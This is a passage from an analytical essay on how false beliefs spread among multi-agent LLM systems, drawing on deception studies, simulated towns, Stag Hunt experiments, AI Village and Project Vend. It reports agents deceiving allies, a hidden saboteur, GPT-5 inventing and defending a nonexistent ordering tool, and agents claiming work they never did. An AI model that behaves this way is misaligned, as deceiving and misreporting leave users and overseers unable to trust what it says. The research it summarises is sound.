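*When Agents Lie* prompts each agent for a plan before it speaks, which may encourage planned deception. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tests this with GPT-5.4 agents that gather resources and write to one another freely in a simulated settlement. The instructions describe the agents' goals as a story and don't mention deception or strategy.

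When all the agents had compatible goals, 28.65% of their messages were scored as deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents and 19.31% in groups with a mixture of goals. Competing agents also hoarded resources and withdrew from the conversation. Because they sent fewer messages, the gap is wider when deception is measured per opportunity to speak. For example, if an ally sends ten messages in ten rounds, three of them deceptive, and a rival sends four, one of them deceptive, their rates are 30% and 25% per message but 30% and 10% per round. In the study, the gap between allies and rivals was 0.65 standard deviations per message and 2.22 per opportunity.

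It is doubtful that the allies were more dishonest. The abstract mentions no check of what the senders knew, and some of the results look more like error than lying. Among allies, rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered premeditated ones by 4.23 to 1, so about four in five deceptive rounds involved no prior plan to deceive. When an agent shares its colleagues' goal and tells them something false without planning to, it looks much like hallucination.

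Fabrication also rose two- to sevenfold between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran down its resources. An agent that repeats an old figure for a shrinking stock will overstate what is left, even if it doesn't mean to mislead. But desperation might also explain the rise if, for instance, agents hid a shortage to keep the others working.

Among competing agents the ratio reversed, with 4.01 premeditated rounds for each impulsive one. They mostly carried out their plans by saying nothing, and between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. The rate of deceptive messages therefore misses much of the most deliberate behaviour and may include honest mistakes, so it is a poor measure of which group is more trustworthy.

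It is hard for the agents to tell a false report from a theft. An agent that reads an inflated stock report and then finds the store empty could easily conclude that an ally has stolen from it.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Most of these games end after a few rounds, too soon for agents to build much of a history with one another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns in parallel for 15 days of real time. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth had a mixed population. Agents could vote on proposals at the town hall, and a proposal with 70% support took effect. These votes could punish or even delete an agent, so a false accusation could have permanent consequences.

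Each agent has three kinds of memory. The platform automatically writes a timestamped record of events and conversations, which the agent can search. The agent also keeps a diary and a separate description of its relationship with every other agent, including labels for alliance, conflict and level of trust. With these labels, the agent doesn't have to work out its relationships from the record each time. But like the notes in the AI Village, the labels contain a conclusion without its evidence, so a mistaken "conflict" label can last until something prompts the agent to look up the original event.

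Towns with identical starting conditions ended very differently, from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population, and the differences were visible within the first week. Agents also behaved differently in the mixed town than among agents of their own model. The study had only one town per condition, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. Its main findings also concern what happened to the towns and provide little evidence about whether agents were right about one another.

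The platform's logs could answer that question. They contain every action, line of dialogue, vote and memory entry, and the team has released log data. None of the figures in this section counts phantom deals, but such a count is possible in principle. One would list every offer and every acceptance in the messages, then find each later message or note that refers to an agreement, and work out

phantom rate = (references to agreements with no matching acceptance) ÷ (all references to agreements)

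The hard part would be deciding what counts as an acceptance, since "sounds good" might be agreement or politeness. The Arena would be an easier place to start than the towns, because its agents negotiate prices by email and the sales data show whether they kept to the agreed prices.

### After a betrayal

How an agent responds to a betrayal depends heavily on its model. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studied this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each earns 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose the stag earn nothing. A player that chooses the hare always earns 3. Before moving, each agent broadcast a single word. In 20 games of five rounds, one agent always announced "stag" and then hunted hare.

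In the first round, the other agents chose the stag 98% of the time. In the second, the share dropped to 43%, and it stayed between 27% and 43% for the rest of the game. In every game where they were betrayed, Mixtral and DeepSeek gave up on the stag permanently after the first betrayal. Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying, even though they could have inferred from their own reasoning or the record of past rounds that the traitor would never change. The models that gave up earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted.

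Giving up on the stag was right in these games, because the betrayal was real and happened every round. Giving up after a false report of betrayal would lose many points. If one mistaken note after the first round led all four players to hunt hare, each would earn 3 points instead of 10 in each of the remaining four rounds, losing 28 of a possible 50 points. A single agent that refused to forgive would be enough to cause this, since hunting stag earns points only when everyone does it.

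One experiment by El Mir and colleagues came close to testing a false report. They told agents in groups with no traitor that each could see messages only from its two neighbours, or only from one central agent. All four agents then chose the stag in 5% of rounds in the first arrangement and in none in the second. When the researchers imposed the same limits without mentioning them, the figures were 100% and 80%. They suggest that agents who know some messages are hidden start to worry about what the unseen players intend. The researchers also didn't tell the unwarned agents how many players there were, so the warning may not explain the entire difference. Still, cooperation in the warned groups ended almost as completely as it did in groups with a real traitor.

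### How one mistake can spoil a long game

Game theorists have worked out what happens when two well-meaning players occasionally misread each other. They usually use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

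Tit for tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players that follow it cooperate forever unless one of them mistakes a cooperation for a defection. If that happens, the mistaken player defects in the next round. The other player copies this defection a round later, when the first has already gone back to cooperating, and the two keep taking turns punishing each other for a defection that never happened.

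The cycle ends only with another mistake. Let *c* be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, *a* the share in which exactly one defects and *d* the share in which both defect. Let ε be the small chance that a player misreads the other's move in a given round.

- When both are cooperating, a mistake by either player starts the alternation, which has a chance of 2ε.
- During the alternation, a mistake by the player about to defect restores cooperation, and a mistake by the player about to cooperate leads to mutual defection. Each has a chance of ε.
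- When both are defecting, a mistake by either player brings back the alternation, again with a chance of 2ε.

Over a long game, the players must enter each state as often as they leave it, so 2ε*c* = ε*a* and ε*a* = 2ε*d*. Therefore *a* is twice *c* and twice *d*, which means that *c* = ¼, *a* = ½ and *d* = ¼. During the alternation a player earns 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. The average payoff is

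¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The players lose a quarter of what they would earn by cooperating. Since ε cancels out, making mistakes rarer doesn't change the long-run average, but the players take longer to reach it.

A small amount of forgiveness solves most of the problem. If each player responds to a defection by cooperating one time in three, the alternation has a one-in-three chance of ending each round. It therefore lasts three rounds on average, and each player loses about 1.5 points. If each player misreads one move in a hundred and also forgives a third of the defections it imagines, the average payoff is about 2.98.

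If a player forgives more than a third of defections, its opponent can gain by defecting. An opponent that defects once against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, it faces retaliation in the next round with probability 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of forgiveness, and retaliation would lose it 3 points. Defecting therefore raises its expected score if 2 is greater than 3(1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above one third. The rule, now known as generous tit for tat, comes from Per Molander's 1985 paper on the optimal level of generosity and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 paper in *Nature*.

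### A false defection in the notes

In this model a misperception affects only one decision, because the player looks at a new move in the next round. But agents with memory notes may read about the same supposed defection at the start of every session.

Suppose the model changes slightly, so that both players are forgiving but one relies in every round on a false note that the other is a defector. That player cooperates only one time in three, whatever the other does. The other player, whose notes are accurate, defects in response to two out of three of these defections, so it defects in four rounds out of nine. The player with the false note earns about 2.70 points per round and the other about 1.59. Their average of 2.15 is lower than that of two plain tit-for-tat players, and it stays there until someone corrects the note.

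The player with the false note loses little, so its results give it hardly any reason to doubt what it wrote. The innocent player now really does defect nearly half the time, and each defection seems to confirm the note. Something similar can happen to an agent with no partner. The $2 fee that the lone vending agent reported to the FBI was charged every day, and each charge looked like another theft.

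Peer confirmation makes forgiveness even harder. In a game like the Stag Hunt, where everyone has to cooperate at once, three agents that share the false note and each independently forgive one time in three will all forgive together in only one round out of 27 on average. If one of them corrects its notes, the other two can persuade it of the false version again. The accused agent could apologise and make amends after a real lapse, but if it has done nothing wrong it can only deny the charge, as a guilty agent would.

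A memory that fades would limit the damage. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had the same five agents negotiate a series of projects, with four votes out of five needed for a deal. One agent secretly preferred that there be no deal. The agents kept no transcripts from one negotiation to the next, only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. In two of the three methods tested, the score changed after each negotiation as follows:

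*τ*(next) = λ*τ* + (1 − λ)*z*

Here *τ* is the old score, *z* is the agent's rating of the other party's latest behaviour, and λ sets how much the old score counts. If λ = 0.7 and an honest party has a score of 0.8, one mistaken rating of zero lowers the score to 0.56. Five more negotiations rated 0.8 bring it back to about 0.76, even if nobody notices the mistake.

Honest parties can still get unfairly low scores, because a saboteur looks like a tough negotiator and the parties can't see each other's private minimum terms. One behaviour that lowered a party's score was rejecting a deal when its vote was decisive, but an honest party should do that when the deal falls below its minimum. The experiment therefore included tough but honest negotiators as well as the saboteur.

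Agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, most reliably when they only counted good and bad behaviour and a fixed rule turned the counts into a score. Knowing who the saboteur was raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the instructions explained how to use the scores. More agreement was not always better. In baseline games, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but in about two thirds of cases a party accepted less than it would have got by walking away.

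If agents make little use of an accurate score without guidance, a mistaken score probably does little harm. A note written as an instruction is different because it already includes the guidance, as in Opus 4.6's line about ignoring the loan campaign.

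## What the cases share, and when a group does worse than one agent

The four episodes have little in common except that in each one, an agent made an unsupported claim and at least one other agent accepted it without looking at the evidence.

| | Contact list (2025) | Charity endorsement (2025) | Loan "attack" (2026) | Shop's "infinite pipeline" (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did not exist | A mailing list of 93 people | Heifer's approval of the agents' tool | A single hostile campaign, and an impersonator | Deals on four continents |
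| Who started it | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5.2 (campaign) and Claude Opus 4.5 (impersonator) | Seymour Cash, the manager |
| Who confirmed it | The other three agents | Three more Claude agents and GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 (campaign) and GLM-5.2 (impersonator) | Claudius, the shopkeeper |
| Where they wrote it down | Every agent's notes, and the name of an empty file | The group chat, Opus 4.1's notes, and emails | Opus 4.6's notes, a numbered list of "patterns", and a draft post | A Slack channel and, by Claudius's count, 27 notes |
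| Cost | Over eight hours of each agent's time | False claims to other charities in Heifer's name | Most of a lender's Ṁ5,000, as far as anyone has reported | A night of computing |
| What ended it | Probably an organiser's explanation on the fourth day | The agents ran out of organisations to email | Probably an outsider's timed account, for the impersonator only | More forceful prompts |

The agents wasted the least effort on the wildest claim, about a pipeline and four continents, because all they could do was celebrate it. They spent most of a week on a duller claim about a mailing list because it gave them something to do.

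No agent inside the group ended any of these beliefs. Agents do correct one another, as they did over the leadership vote and GitHub Pages, but people rarely write long accounts of mistakes that another agent quickly fixed. The well-documented cases are therefore mostly ones in which correction failed. They can't show how often groups go wrong, but they do suggest how a group might do worse than one agent.

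### Why a group might do worse

A lone agent reads its instructions, its own notes and the results of its tools. An agent in a group also reads messages from other agents, which arrive in its context window much as search results do. In the Heifer campaign, most of the agents knew of the charity's replies only through such messages. According to AI Digest, the agents had discovered on 22 October that they couldn't see the files on each other's computers, so they had to share everything by chat. Haiku probably never saw Heifer's email, only Sonnet 4.5's summary of it.

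An agent can even mistake another agent's message for its own memory. After Opus 4.5 reported a reader's comment, Sonnet 4.5 told the group that the comment was on Sonnet's blog, "as I mentioned earlier", before searching the blog for it. *The Best Lack All Conviction* points out that only Opus had mentioned the comment.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, as Claudius and its manager did when both welcomed an illegal contract for onions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, measured how much a shared model determines what a group agrees on. Twenty agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each started with an assigned position (for, neutral or against) and read its neighbours' statements. In the DeGroot model, a standard theory of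 how opinions spread, everyone repeatedly averages their neighbours' views, so the group should settle on a weighted average of its starting positions. The agents converged, but the theory predicted the side they settled on only 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, and groups discussing veganism leaned towards approval.

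Agreement among twenty such agents mainly reflects the model's own leaning. But these questions were matters of opinion, and a model has no particular leaning on whether a mailing list exists. That may be why o3's starting claim decided the outcome in the Village, while starting positions mattered little here.

Agents in a group find files that other agents made, and an agent that finds one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" has only the name to go on. A lone agent also comes back to its own files, but its notes usually include something about why it made them. A group also has more copies of a false claim to correct. If each of four agents has an independent 80% chance of correcting its notes after a denial, all four will do so only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and an agent that doesn't can bring the claim back.

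Finally, checking may be nobody's job. Any agent could have asked Sonnet 4.5 to paste Heifer's email into the chat, but none had a reason to think this was its job rather than a colleague's. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a similar gap in a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with agents in 2025. When he asked about their weekend, several described hikes they could not have taken. After he logged off, they kept planning a company outing in the wilderness until the conversation had used up his $30 of prepaid credit. One agent's instructions made it chief executive, but the software gave it no control over the others.

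### The arithmetic of repetition

Repetition can do a lot of damage when an agent takes it for independent support. Suppose the budget agent in the office example gives odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that the paper supplier has agreed to hold its price. It then reads a colleague's report that the supplier agreed. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of the report if the claim is false)

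If the colleague would send such a report 60% of the time when there is an agreement and 20% of the time when there is none, the report triples the odds of an agreement to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

Now suppose that four colleagues send the same message. If each of them has judged the supplier's emails separately, the budget agent should triple the odds four times:

¼ × 3⁴ = 81/4, which is a chance of 81/85, or 95%

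If three of the four are only echoing the first, they would have written the same thing whether or not the supplier had agreed. Their messages therefore don't change the odds, and the chance of a deal stays at 43%. An agent that treats the echoes as independent evidence would instead be almost certain of the deal.

Real groups are often somewhere in between. If each of the other three colleagues looks at the emails half the time and otherwise repeats the first report, each would send the message 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Each of their messages multiplies the odds by 4/3, and all four messages together bring the chance to 64%. To calculate this, the budget agent would have to know how often its colleagues check, which a group chat doesn't show. The four messages also may not come from four agents, since one claim can reach an agent through the chat, its own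 notes, an email and a file name.

GLM-5.2's count of attacks in the loan case had the same weakness, because the loan itself had caused most of the messages it counted.

Agents don't always give repeated claims full weight. In the Mandela experiments, one misleading speaker overturned about 37% of a model's right answers. Seven speakers overturned about 56%, whereas they would have overturned 96% if each had had an independent 37% chance. The models may have discounted the repetition, or they may have known some answers too well to be swayed. In the trials by Xie and colleagues, the effects of messages from several neighbours did compound roughly as if they were independent, but those agents were copying a codeword and had no answer of their own to defend.

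### What agents do without a colleague's help

Single agents escalate too, as the complaint to the FBI showed. Andon Labs also published a conversation in which GPT-5 defended a tool that didn't exist. Asked how it ordered from Amazon, the agent said it used a script that logged into the company's account and filled a shopping cart. Asked for more, it described the browser software and the stored login. When the questioner said he didn't think the tool existed, the agent answered that he couldn't see the script because it ran on a separate server. Asked for the tool's name, it gave one, with a list of inputs and outputs. Andon Labs thinks this looks more like deception than confusion, so the agent may never have believed in the tool. But its story grew at every step without anyone agreeing with it.

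Village agents also exaggerate even when no colleague has given them a false report, as they did in the emails about the puzzle game. AI Village gives other examples from goals in which each agent described its own work. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it had not matched any pieces, and Sonnet 3.7 claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests.

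*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists consistency conflicts among the problems that teams have and single agents don't. But in the Heifer case, Opus 4.1's own notes conflicted, recording both the rejection and the "social proof". An agent that works over many sessions relies on notes from earlier sessions that it can't question, much as a team member might rely on notes from an absent colleague.

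Passing work from one agent to another can also reduce errors. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, each handover lowered the hallucination score by 0.072 on average, although some of the improvement came from putting a different model last.

The most direct comparison from the Village is a brief remark in Tekofsky's review of 2025. The organisers ran a few experiments in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, and it was typically about as effective as the whole group. We would expect lone agents to do better than the group if shared false beliefs were ruining its work, and worse if colleagues caught one another's mistakes. But a group could be wrong more often than a lone agent and still be as effective because it does more work.

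Something like this may have happened when the agents competed to win as many games as possible in a week. The chat that spread o3's contact list also spread useful facts, because agents announced which games they were beating and others copied their choices. The copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had found.

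Project Vend offers only a rough before-and-after comparison. Claudius lost money and claimed to be human in the month or so when Anthropic had it work alone. The profits and the all-night conversations came after it got a manager, but its model, tools and instructions had also changed.

### The same task with one agent and with several

Controlled comparisons of groups with single agents have had mixed results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared one model with a panel, a debate and a hierarchy, each made of copies of that model, on the same clinical questions. In the panel, three specialists answered separately and a moderator kept only the conclusions that at least two of them supported. In the debate, three agents read one another's answers over two rounds before a final agent combined them. In the hierarchy, three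 agents made proposals, three more rewrote them, and one wrote the final answer.

The researchers ran four models on three tasks, with 200 items each, and made 36 comparisons between a group and a single agent. Another language model split each written explanation into single claims and checked them against reference material, such as an expert's explanation or the patient's notes. The groups scored higher on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons. They made clearly fewer false or unsupported claims in four comparisons and clearly more in eight, and in the other 24 the difference was too small to be sure of. All four improvements came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases came from the other three. Chance alone would produce about two clear differences in 36 comparisons, so most of the twelve are probably real.

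This table gives the share of flagged claims on medical exam questions for the models at the two extremes, in per cent.

| Model and group size | Alone | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 3 agents | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 7 agents | – | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 3 agents | 29.7 | 32.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 7 agents | – | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

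The difference between the models was much larger than any effect of putting agents in groups. When the researchers replaced only the last agent in Llama's hierarchy with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of claims that the references contradicted fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, close to the 4.2% for GPT-5.4-mini alone. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the proposals and Llama was the last agent, the share was 3.1%.

Jang and colleagues suspect that groups help only models that can use a correction. When they showed each model its own flagged errors and asked for a rewrite, GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%. Llama cut its by 10%, a drop that could be noise. Four models are too few to establish the pattern. The agents had no tools, notes or history, so the study measured false statements rather than beliefs that a group keeps and acts on.

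*The More the Better?* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on a financial review task, using four models. With Qwen3.5 27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, the team caught more of what the paper calls masked defects. But it also raised more false alarms with three of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both sizes of Qwen. Some of the team's advantage probably came from having several attempts. Against a majority vote of three tries by the single agent, the team had a clear lead on masked defects only with Haiku 5.5, by 8.7 percentage points. A group assigned to look for problems may well report more of them, both real and imagined, as the agents in the loan case did after an actual break-in.

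In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes much larger error amplification factors, 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator. These seem to come from the DeepMind study's other measure, which estimates the extra computation that failed coordination causes. They can hardly be ratios of error rates, because no group can fail more than 100% of the time, so a factor of 17.2 would require a lone agent that fails on fewer than 6% of tasks.

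*Biological Motifs* also offers a theorem on why groups amplify errors. If *n* agents each do one part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability *p*, and a single wrong part spoils the result, then

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five agents each do one part of a job with a 10% error rate, the job fails 41% of the time, about four times as often as a one-part job done by one agent. A coordinator that catches three in four errors cuts this to 12%. But a single agent that did all five parts with the same error rate would also fail 41% of the time. The failure rate rises because the job has more parts, and the group's advantage is that one agent can be assigned to check the work.

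According to Science News, the DeepMind researchers found that the difficulty of a task matters less than whether it divides into parts that don't depend on one another. Several agents can read separate news reports and company filings faster than one agent can read them in turn. The search for the contact list didn't divide this way, because four agents were looking for the same thing in much the same places.

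These counts are also biased. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned trips and the booking agent's instructions contained a wrong destination. An agent that reports this mistake has to mention the wrong city, and the model that graded the messages had counted such reports as hallucinations. A lone agent has no teammates to report on, so this grading makes groups look worse than they are.

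### A simulated company that lost the cause of an outage

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports the clearest case of a team that went wrong where one agent did not. Its author simulated a service company with email, Slack, work orders and billing records. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk. An important customer, Clearwater Medical, had an outage, and the evidence about it arrived in stages. The decisive evidence arrived in about the fifth round and was visible to all five agents.

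By then the agents had already written their own accounts. Finance mentioned "release timing" but left out a decision to hold an approval, which was part of the cause. Engineering worked from finance's line and described only the order of the release. Operations read engineering's line and marked the work order as being monitored. By the sixth round the company's records no longer contained the cause. The clock that measured the outage against the company's service guarantee had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review.

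Even after the evidence in the fifth round, each agent wrote another report in line with its earlier one. Pressure from the company's leadership made no difference. A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not drift. It presumably handled every department's information itself, so the result may depend on how the information was divided rather than on the number of agents.

The author had trouble getting teams to drift from the facts. Teams stayed accurate when the raw evidence was visible early, when the prompts told them to read carefully and revise stale explanations, or when every agent could read the same lasting memo. The author treated these versions as flawed and kept changing the set-up until the teams went wrong. The final result shows that such drift can happen, but not how often, and the author doesn't report how many runs it took. The discarded versions are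 at least as informative, since they suggest what keeps a group accurate. Two of them gave the agents a common source before any agent had a summary to defend.

### What ended the false beliefs, and what failed

Agents that recovered did so mainly because they had access to the record. Sonnet 3.7 settled the leadership vote by opening the responses, and Gemini stopped believing in its adversary after two commands worked. But access alone isn't enough. Opus 4.1 had Heifer's rejection in its notes, and the five agents in the simulated company all saw the decisive evidence. In both cases the agents had already begun to write something that the evidence contradicted, and nothing required them to go back and compare the two.

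Required checks create that obligation. Claudius stopped promising unrealistic prices once it had to research prices first, and Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. The check has to use a source outside the conversation. The agents that marked a metrics file as "verified" had also checked it, but at least one of them compared the file only with its own copy.

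Separate roles have a more mixed record. Clothius, the agent that made merchandise for the same shop, did well with its own products and tools, and it never had to summarise what Claudius was doing. In the simulated company, separate roles caused the trouble, because each agent cut the story down to what concerned its department. floomf2653 partly blames the loan affair on combining an agent devoted to money with one devoted to the wellbeing of AIs. Separate roles seem to work better when they divide the work than when they give each agent its own version of the same events.

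Removing the agent that started the confusion helped the Village in o3's case. Before o3 was removed, AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* suggested that the venue hunt would have gone much better with one of the Claude agents in charge. But o3 wrote none of the emails about Heifer or the puzzle game, which the Claude agents filled with claims they had made up themselves. Removing an agent also doesn't remove its claims from the other agents' notes.

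Humans often failed to correct the agents just by telling them they were wrong. Several visitors told the agents that the contact list didn't exist, and GPT-5 answered each doubt about its Amazon tool with more detail. Corrections worked better when they came with something the agent could use. Binksmith explained how the false line had got into the agents' notes, and an employee named the law that the onion contract would break. In another case from Andon Labs, an agent running a "Happy Hour" had agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After somebody asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent compared costs of about $493,345 with $40 of revenue, asked for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

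A supervisor running on the same model was a weak safeguard in Project Vend, and the clinical experiments suggest that more copies of the model wouldn't have helped much. When Jang and colleagues increased their groups from three agents to seven, the share of flagged claims rose by half a percentage point on the medical exam questions and fell by less than that on questions about patients' notes.
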